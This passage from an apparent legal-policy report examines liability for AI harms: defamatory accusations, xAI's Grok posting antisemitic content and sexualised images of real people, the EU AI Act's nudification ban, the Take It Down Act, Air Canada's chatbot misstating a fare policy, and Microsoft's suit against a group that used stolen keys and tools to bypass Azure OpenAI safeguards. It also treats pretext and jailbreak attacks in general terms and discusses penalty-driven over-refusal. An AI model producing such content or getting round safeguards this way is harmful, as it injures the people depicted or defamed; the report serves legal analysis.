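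Miers's argument is weakest when the model invents an accusation that was in neither the prompt nor the training data, because it is then hard to name anyone else who provided it. The argument is strongest when a user supplies the accusation and asks the model only to fix the grammar, since the model then does little more than a word processor. Between these cases, a court would have to decide how much the model added. For example, a user might ask for an article saying that a surgeon was drunk at work, and the model might make the accusation more convincing by inventing a date, a patient and a quotation from a nurse.

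### When a user publishes the text

Someone who has a model write a false accusation and then posts it is responsible for it much as if they had written it themselves. If the user made the accusation up, it is easy to show that they knew it was false, which satisfies even the actual malice standard. Asking the model for satire or a scene in a novel doesn't help the user if they post the result without that label, because readers see only an article about a real person.

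If a user publishes an accusation that the model invented, believing it to be true, a private person who sues the user would still usually have to show negligence. A public figure would have to show that the user had serious doubts about the accusation. A user who saw the company's warning that the chatbot makes mistakes, and then published a claim of child abuse without checking it, will find it harder to argue that they took reasonable care.

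Section 230 protects users as well as services when they pass on information that someone else provided. If a court decides that the AI company created an accusation, a user who merely reposts it online could argue that Section 230 protects them because it came from another source. A user who asked the model to write the accusation could not argue this, because they helped create it.

The company may still face a claim after the user publishes. American law can hold the original source of a statement responsible for repetition it should have expected, and a company that offers to write press releases knows that people publish them. But the plaintiff would have to prove fault. When a user presents an accusation as genuine reporting, the company usually can't know that it is false. A request that openly asks for lies about a named person gives the model a clear reason to refuse, and a company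 that hasn't trained it to do so could look negligent. Even then, a public figure would have to show that someone at the company knew about the request, and in most cases no employee will have read it.

The victim may have practical reasons to sue the company anyway, since the user may be anonymous, live abroad or have no money, as is often the case with political disinformation. A court can order the company to hand over account records that might identify the user, but only if the user went through the company's own service. Nobody keeps such records when a model like Apertus runs on the user's own computer.

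## Grok and the duties of the company that runs the model

Google answered Robby Starbuck's lawsuit partly by blaming the prompts. Elon Musk had offered a similar excuse in July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler on X. Musk said Grok had been "manipulated" and was "too compliant to user prompts" (Browning, 2026, *Libel by Chatbot*).

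xAI both develops Grok and operates it. It had also bought X in March 2025, and Grok has an account there that replies publicly to users' posts. No outside supplier or platform could therefore share the blame. Whether the excuse works depends on whether users overcame the company's safeguards or the company had left them little to overcome.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

xAI published its own explanation on 12 July. It traced the posts to a change in the software that runs Grok's account on X, and said that the language model itself was not at fault. For 16 hours, outdated code had made Grok susceptible to the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. xAI singled out instructions that told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of giving offence, to match the tone of a post and to reply like a human. These, it said, had led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its values. xAI apologised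 for the "horrific behavior", removed the code and, as Browning quotes it, "refactored the entire system to prevent further abuse".

This only partly supports Musk. Some users did provoke Grok, and a chatbot told to match the tone of extremist posts can do so only when it is given one. But xAI gave Grok that instruction, and operators' instructions normally take priority over users' messages, so the users were encouraging behavior the company had already asked for.

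xAI also had reason to be careful with such changes. In May 2025, Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI had blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt.

xAI's finding also does not clear it as a developer, because a well-trained model should decline to praise Hitler even if its operator tells it to be blunt. xAI could have measured how much the old instructions and the model's training each contributed by sending the same user posts to the same model with and without those instructions, but it reported no such comparison in its statement.

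### Sexualised pictures of real people

The second episode involved hardly any manipulation. In late December 2025, X made it easier to edit pictures on the site with Grok. Users began replying to photographs of women with plain requests to show them in bikinis or see-through clothing, and Grok posted the results under the original photographs. Grok seems to have had little training or filtering against these requests, so users didn't have to claim to be artists, doctors or novelists. The requests were therefore not framing attacks, and many were not jailbreaks at all.

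xAI had also had a warning. In August 2025, The Verge reported that Grok's video tool, in a "spicy" mode that xAI offered, had produced topless footage of Taylor Swift for a reporter who had not asked for nudity.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had earlier sued without success, estimated that Grok posted roughly 3 million sexualised pictures over 11 days, or about 190 a minute. It based this on a sample of 20,000 of the approximately 4.6 million pictures Grok posted in that period. It estimated that about 23,000 of those sexualised pictures appeared to show children. That figure corresponds to only about 100 pictures in the sample, so random sampling error alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low.

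The group didn't look at the prompts, so its total mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures of invented people. The total also includes pictures of people in underwear or swimwear. The estimate is good evidence that sexualised pictures were a large part of what Grok made, but it doesn't show how many people Grok undressed without their consent.

X first put the responsibility on users. At the start of January 2026, it announced through its safety account that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 9 January, X limited Grok's image generation on the site to paying subscribers. Five days later, it said it had blocked all users, including subscribers, from editing photographs of real people with Grok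 to show them in revealing clothing.

The last of these changes restricted every user at once but took about two weeks to introduce, which suggests that the company could have acted earlier. The measures also did not apply to Grok's built-in assistant, according to a Politico report cited in BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that had found explicit AI-generated content still on the Grok platform. Blocking new requests does not remove old pictures, so leaving them online is a separate failure.

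### The investigations so far

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a case on 12 January 2026. When X announced its changes, Ofcom called them a "welcome development" but kept the case open, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. In February Ofcom planned an audit in which its researchers would test X and Grok with their own accounts.

Ofcom is investigating X as a social network. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records that Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the investigation. Britain's Online Safety Act mainly covers services where users share content or search the web. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* explains that the Act treats an AI-generated picture shared on a social network like any other post. The Act doesn't cover a chatbot that talks only to its own user, doesn't search several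 websites and can't produce pornography. Ofcom is therefore examining whether X assessed the risk, took proportionate steps to keep illegal pictures from users and removed them quickly, rather than whether xAI trained Grok properly.

Eleven months later, the case has produced no finding on Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes how Ofcom narrowed the case on 14 October. Ofcom had found that some accounts without age checks could reach pornography on X, a problem not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed this, and Ofcom set aside that part of the case without a ruling. It is still investigating whether X met its duties on illegal content. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block a service.

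In January, the European Commission opened its own investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* points out that this law can apply to Grok because X built it into a platform, but may not apply to a separate app that only undresses people. Data protection authorities in Britain and Ireland and California's attorney general also opened investigations, and French police searched X's Paris offices in February in a criminal inquiry. Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest, blocking Grok in January and restoring access within weeks, after the company gave assurances.

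### What the EU has banned

The EU closed part of this gap when the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added two bans to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Until then, EU law had dealt with deepfakes indirectly, through privacy and transparency rules. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's negotiators, said there was a perceived "lacuna in the law" (Euronews, 2026). Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

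One ban covers systems that make or alter realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other covers systems that make child sexual abuse material, whether or not it shows a real child.

A company that puts a system on the market breaks these rules if the system's purpose is to make such material. It also breaks them if three conditions are all met: the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", a user can get it without significantly modifying the system, and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent the material and correct any misuse that the company sees or others report.

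The law's introductory notes, called recitals, list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering prompts and pictures, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. They must account for known and foreseeable ways to bypass them.

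Under that last requirement, a company largely can't blame user manipulation when a well-known framing attack succeeds. A user who claims that a fake nude is for an art course doesn't modify the system, and a company can foresee the claim because researchers have published such pretexts for years. The outcome must also be reproducible, so a one-off result would probably not break the ban. New pretexts are harder to judge because the company may not have been able to foresee them, but it has to respond once someone reports one. OpenAI's slow reaction to Mindgard's report shows that the speed of that response could matter a great deal.

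The law sets no acceptable failure rate. It is unclear, for example, whether the 0.52% that OpenAI measured for sexual prompts on Images 2.5 would be a sufficient reduction if the pictures were fake nudes of real people. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

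The ban also doesn't cover all the pictures behind the scandal that led to it. It applies to exposed genitals, buttocks and female breasts, but not to realistic pictures of partly dressed people whose intimate parts are covered, so it would exclude many of the bikini pictures that Grok made. It also wouldn't apply to cartoons, nudes of people who don't exist, or edits that only change the background or brightness of an existing intimate picture.

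### Who is bound, and the penalties

The AI Act divides responsibility between "providers" and "deployers", terms that don't correspond exactly to developers and operators. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

| Who | Usual role under the AI Act | What the ban requires |
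|---|---|---|
| A developer that offers its own model in an app, such as xAI | Provider | Adequate safeguards, and correction of known misuse |
| An operator that builds an app on another company's model and sells it under its own name | Provider of the app | The same, for its own app |
| A business that uses a ready-made system in its work | Deployer | Not to use it to make the banned material |
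| A private person at home | Neither | Nothing under this ban, but criminal law may apply |

Most companies that this report calls operators are thus providers, even if they never trained a model. A deployer breaks the ban only if it sets out to make the banned material, so a business that gets such a picture by accident does not break it. Someone who makes a fake nude of a classmate for fun is the person most people would blame first, but that person is not a deployer and has to be dealt with through national criminal law and claims by the victim.

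The amended AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies to anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, including providers based outside the EU.

*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) names national market surveillance authorities as the main enforcers of the ban. For Grok, however, the Commission would probably enforce it. The European Parliament and Council gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive power, with some exceptions, over AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same group of companies develops both. The Commission also gets powers over AI systems embedded in very large platforms, such as X.

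The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €700 million. A small firm with a turnover of €20 million could pay up to €1.4 million, rather than a €35 million fine that would ruin it.

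### The duty to remove pictures

American federal law has focused on publication. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate pictures of someone without consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty and can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

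The Act's removal duty applies to services that mainly host content from users. X is one, but an app that gives a picture only to the user who asked for it generally isn't. The criminal part is hard to apply to Grok's replies on X because the user asked for the picture and Grok's account posted it, so a court would have to decide who knowingly published it. The Act's definition of an intimate picture also leaves out ordinary bikini pictures, much as the EU ban does.

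A pretext can't defeat a removal duty, because the person in the picture knows whether she consented and the platform doesn't need to know what the user told the model. But she has to find the picture first, and 48 hours is long enough for thousands of people to copy it. The law also makes it safer for a platform to remove too much than too little, since it protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith and gives the person who posted it no formal way to object.

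Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, criticise EU law for setting no fixed removal deadline, whereas the United States and Britain now both require removal within 48 hours. A ban on unsafe systems complements a removal deadline because it can prevent pictures that victims would never have found, while the deadline helps with pictures from systems that regulators cannot reach.

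### Businesses that use another company's model

Most businesses with a chatbot didn't train the model behind it. Two cases from 2024 show how the manipulation excuse works for them.

In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, tried to find a missing parcel through the delivery company DPD's chatbot. It couldn't help, so he amused himself by asking it for a poem about how useless it was. It wrote one, swore at him when he asked it to, and criticised DPD. His screenshots spread widely on X. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the chat.

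Beauchamp had clearly led the chatbot into this, and nobody took the poem for DPD's opinion of itself. DPD was embarrassed, but it would have had a good defence if he had claimed to be offended by swearing he had requested. Even so, DPD's explanation resembled xAI's in one respect, which was that a change by the company had removed a limit that the user then tested.

A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* the next month. The case involved no manipulation. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to its answer, he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued. Air Canada didn't actually grant the reduction after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

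Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have followed a link to the correct policy, because he had no reason to doubt one part of the website more than another. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

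The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it applies ordinary law about the information businesses give customers. The company that supplied the chatbot's technology doesn't appear in it. Under this approach, an operator answers to its customers first and can then try to recover its loss from the supplier.

If Moffatt had instead pressed the chatbot to play a generous airline that gave everyone free tickets, he could not reasonably have relied on its answer. Manipulation is therefore a good defence against a claim by the user responsible, but a much weaker one against a claim by anyone else. The women whose photographs Grok altered hadn't prompted it, and a user's trick gives the company no more right to harm them.

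### What developers demand of operators

Developers pass some of these duties on to operators by contract. Anthropic's usage policy requires operators to tell customers that they are talking to an AI. It also requires a qualified person to review automatically published journalism, and advice to consumers in fields such as law, medicine and finance, before it goes out. This review would catch some accusations that the model invented and some that a user induced.

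OpenAI's policies forbid the use of its models for non-consensual intimate content. Its technical guidance also asks operators to include a coded identifier for the user with each request, which lets OpenAI act against one abusive user without cutting off the operator's whole service. This arrangement draws on what each company knows, since the operator knows the customer and OpenAI can recognise an attack it has seen in other products.

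A contract works only if someone enforces it. A developer loses revenue when it cuts off a large customer, and victims usually can't enforce the contract because they aren't parties to it. xAI's acceptable use policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people when Grok was generating undressed images of them on X. Because the same company developed and operated Grok, no one outside it had a contractual power to withdraw the model.

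### Microsoft's suit over Storm-2139

A company can also take legal action against people who misuse its service. In December 2024, Microsoft filed a lawsuit in a Virginia federal court against a group it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, the group collected customers' access keys that had leaked online and used them to reach the company's Azure OpenAI service. Some members built tools to get around the safeguards, others resold access, and buyers used it to make harmful images, including fake intimate images of celebrities.

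The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. Members of the group then began blaming each other, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to name others. In February 2025, Microsoft publicly named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it had also identified two people in the United States.

The explanation that users manipulated the model fits this case much better than it fits Grok's, because the group stole access, built special software and sold the result. Microsoft used information it had as the operator to trace the group. Account records alone would have been of limited use at first, though, because the keys were stolen and the abusive requests would have seemed to come from innocent customers.

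Lawsuits work best against a small group that supplies many others. A company can't bring a similar case against each of the people who typed a one-line request to Grok, and it would have little reason to if it had offered them the feature. X's threat in January 2026 to punish users had the same weakness, because the company would have had to judge a huge number of pictures after publication. Restricting the tool could have prevented many of them.

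### Should the operator carry the duty?

The main argument for placing duties on operators is that they can prevent the harm most easily. They choose the system prompt, the filters and the features, and a single change protects everyone. They see failed attempts as well as successful ones, so they can spot a pretext while it is spreading. Users are numerous and often anonymous, and the person in a picture has no control over the tool. Without liability, operators can also keep the income from the service while others bear the damage.

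This argument applies less well to an operator that rents a model and can't retrain it or see inside it. It can still add filters, limit the chatbot to the company's business and switch it off, as DPD did, but the developer is better placed to fix failures inside the model. Relying on logs also reduces users' privacy, as any monitoring does. And if a law punished companies only for misuse they had seen, they would have a reason not to look for it. The EU ban limits this problem by also covering misuse that a company should have foreseen.

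The most developed objection is that such duties chill speech, because xAI has taken it to court. xAI sued a few days before a Minnesota law took effect on 1 August 2026. The law bans technology that adds realistic intimate parts to pictures of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. *xAI Argues Minnesota’s Ban on ‘Nudification’ Violates the First Amendment* (Cortright, 2026) quotes the company's claim that the law is an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". Minnesota replies that the law is narrowly tailored, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI Loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

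On 4 September, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after it passed and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that the judge also found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state. xAI has appealed, and Minnesota can enforce the law in the meantime. The decision doesn't settle whether the law violates the right to free speech.

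A rough calculation shows why a large penalty can suppress lawful pictures. Suppose a company earns one cent from a lawful picture and pays $500,000 for an unlawful one. If p is the chance that a request leads to an unlawful picture, the company gains from answering only if

(1 − p) × $0.01 > p × $500,000,

which means that p must be below about 1 in 50 million. Now suppose that a lawful picture is worth $1 to the user and that an unlawful one does $500,000 of harm. Answering would then be worthwhile for society up to a risk of about 1 in 500,000. The company would refuse every request between these two levels, because it bears the whole penalty but receives only a hundredth of the benefit.

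A fixed penalty can lead to too little caution instead of too much if the state rarely catches violations. If the state penalises only one violation in 1,000, the expected penalty is $500, and the company gains from answering whenever the risk is below about 1 in 50,000. That threshold is ten times the level that would be best for society.

A rule based on adequate safeguards should chill less speech, because a company that meets the standard isn't penalized for the few pictures that still get through. The European Parliament and Council cite this as one reason the EU ban is a proportionate limit on expression, along with its restriction to realistic pictures of identifiable people. But until companies know which safeguards are adequate, they may still refuse legitimate requests as a precaution, and medical illustrators and artists who work with real, consenting models would notice this first.

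Small firms have a related worry, because they can't spend months testing filters. The EU's lower maximum fines for small firms help, as does the rule that safeguards need only be reasonable for the particular system. A small operator can also rent a model that already has good safeguards. An operator that runs an open model has to add its own, and the ready-made moderation tools that Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested missed a substantial share of harmful pictures.

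While the law was under negotiation, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that companies with appropriate safeguards shouldn't be liable when others misuse or jailbreak their systems. The final text largely follows this, but it also requires companies to correct safeguard failures that people report to them.

Duties on operators are hardest to apply to open models, because a copy that someone runs at home has no operator. The consumer organisation BEUC warned in *Next steps AI Omnibus* (2026) that the ban could affect the legality of open general-purpose models, which also have many harmless uses. Under the final text, what corrections are reasonable depends partly on how the developer releases the system, including whether the release is open source. A developer can publish a safer version but can't recall the copies that people already have. If removing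 the safeguards requires retraining the model, the developer could also argue that the retraining is a significant technical modification.

The websites that offer such models to others do have operators, though they can be hard to reach. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with such material. Manipulated sexual pictures of eight women were online at the time. For 22 members, a page with their name and biography or portrait linked directly to an AI tool for making such pictures. Because a name in search results doesn't prove that a picture ever existed, the figure of 50 measures exposure rather than the number of victims.

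Much of the harm comes from small sites, often based offshore, that may ignore European fines. Shultz and colleagues therefore want the ban to cover gateway pages and the misuse of open models, with duties for app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars. These businesses can't check individual prompts, but they can stop serving a site that openly advertises undressing people. Identifying such a site is much easier than deciding whether a user's stated reason for a picture is true.
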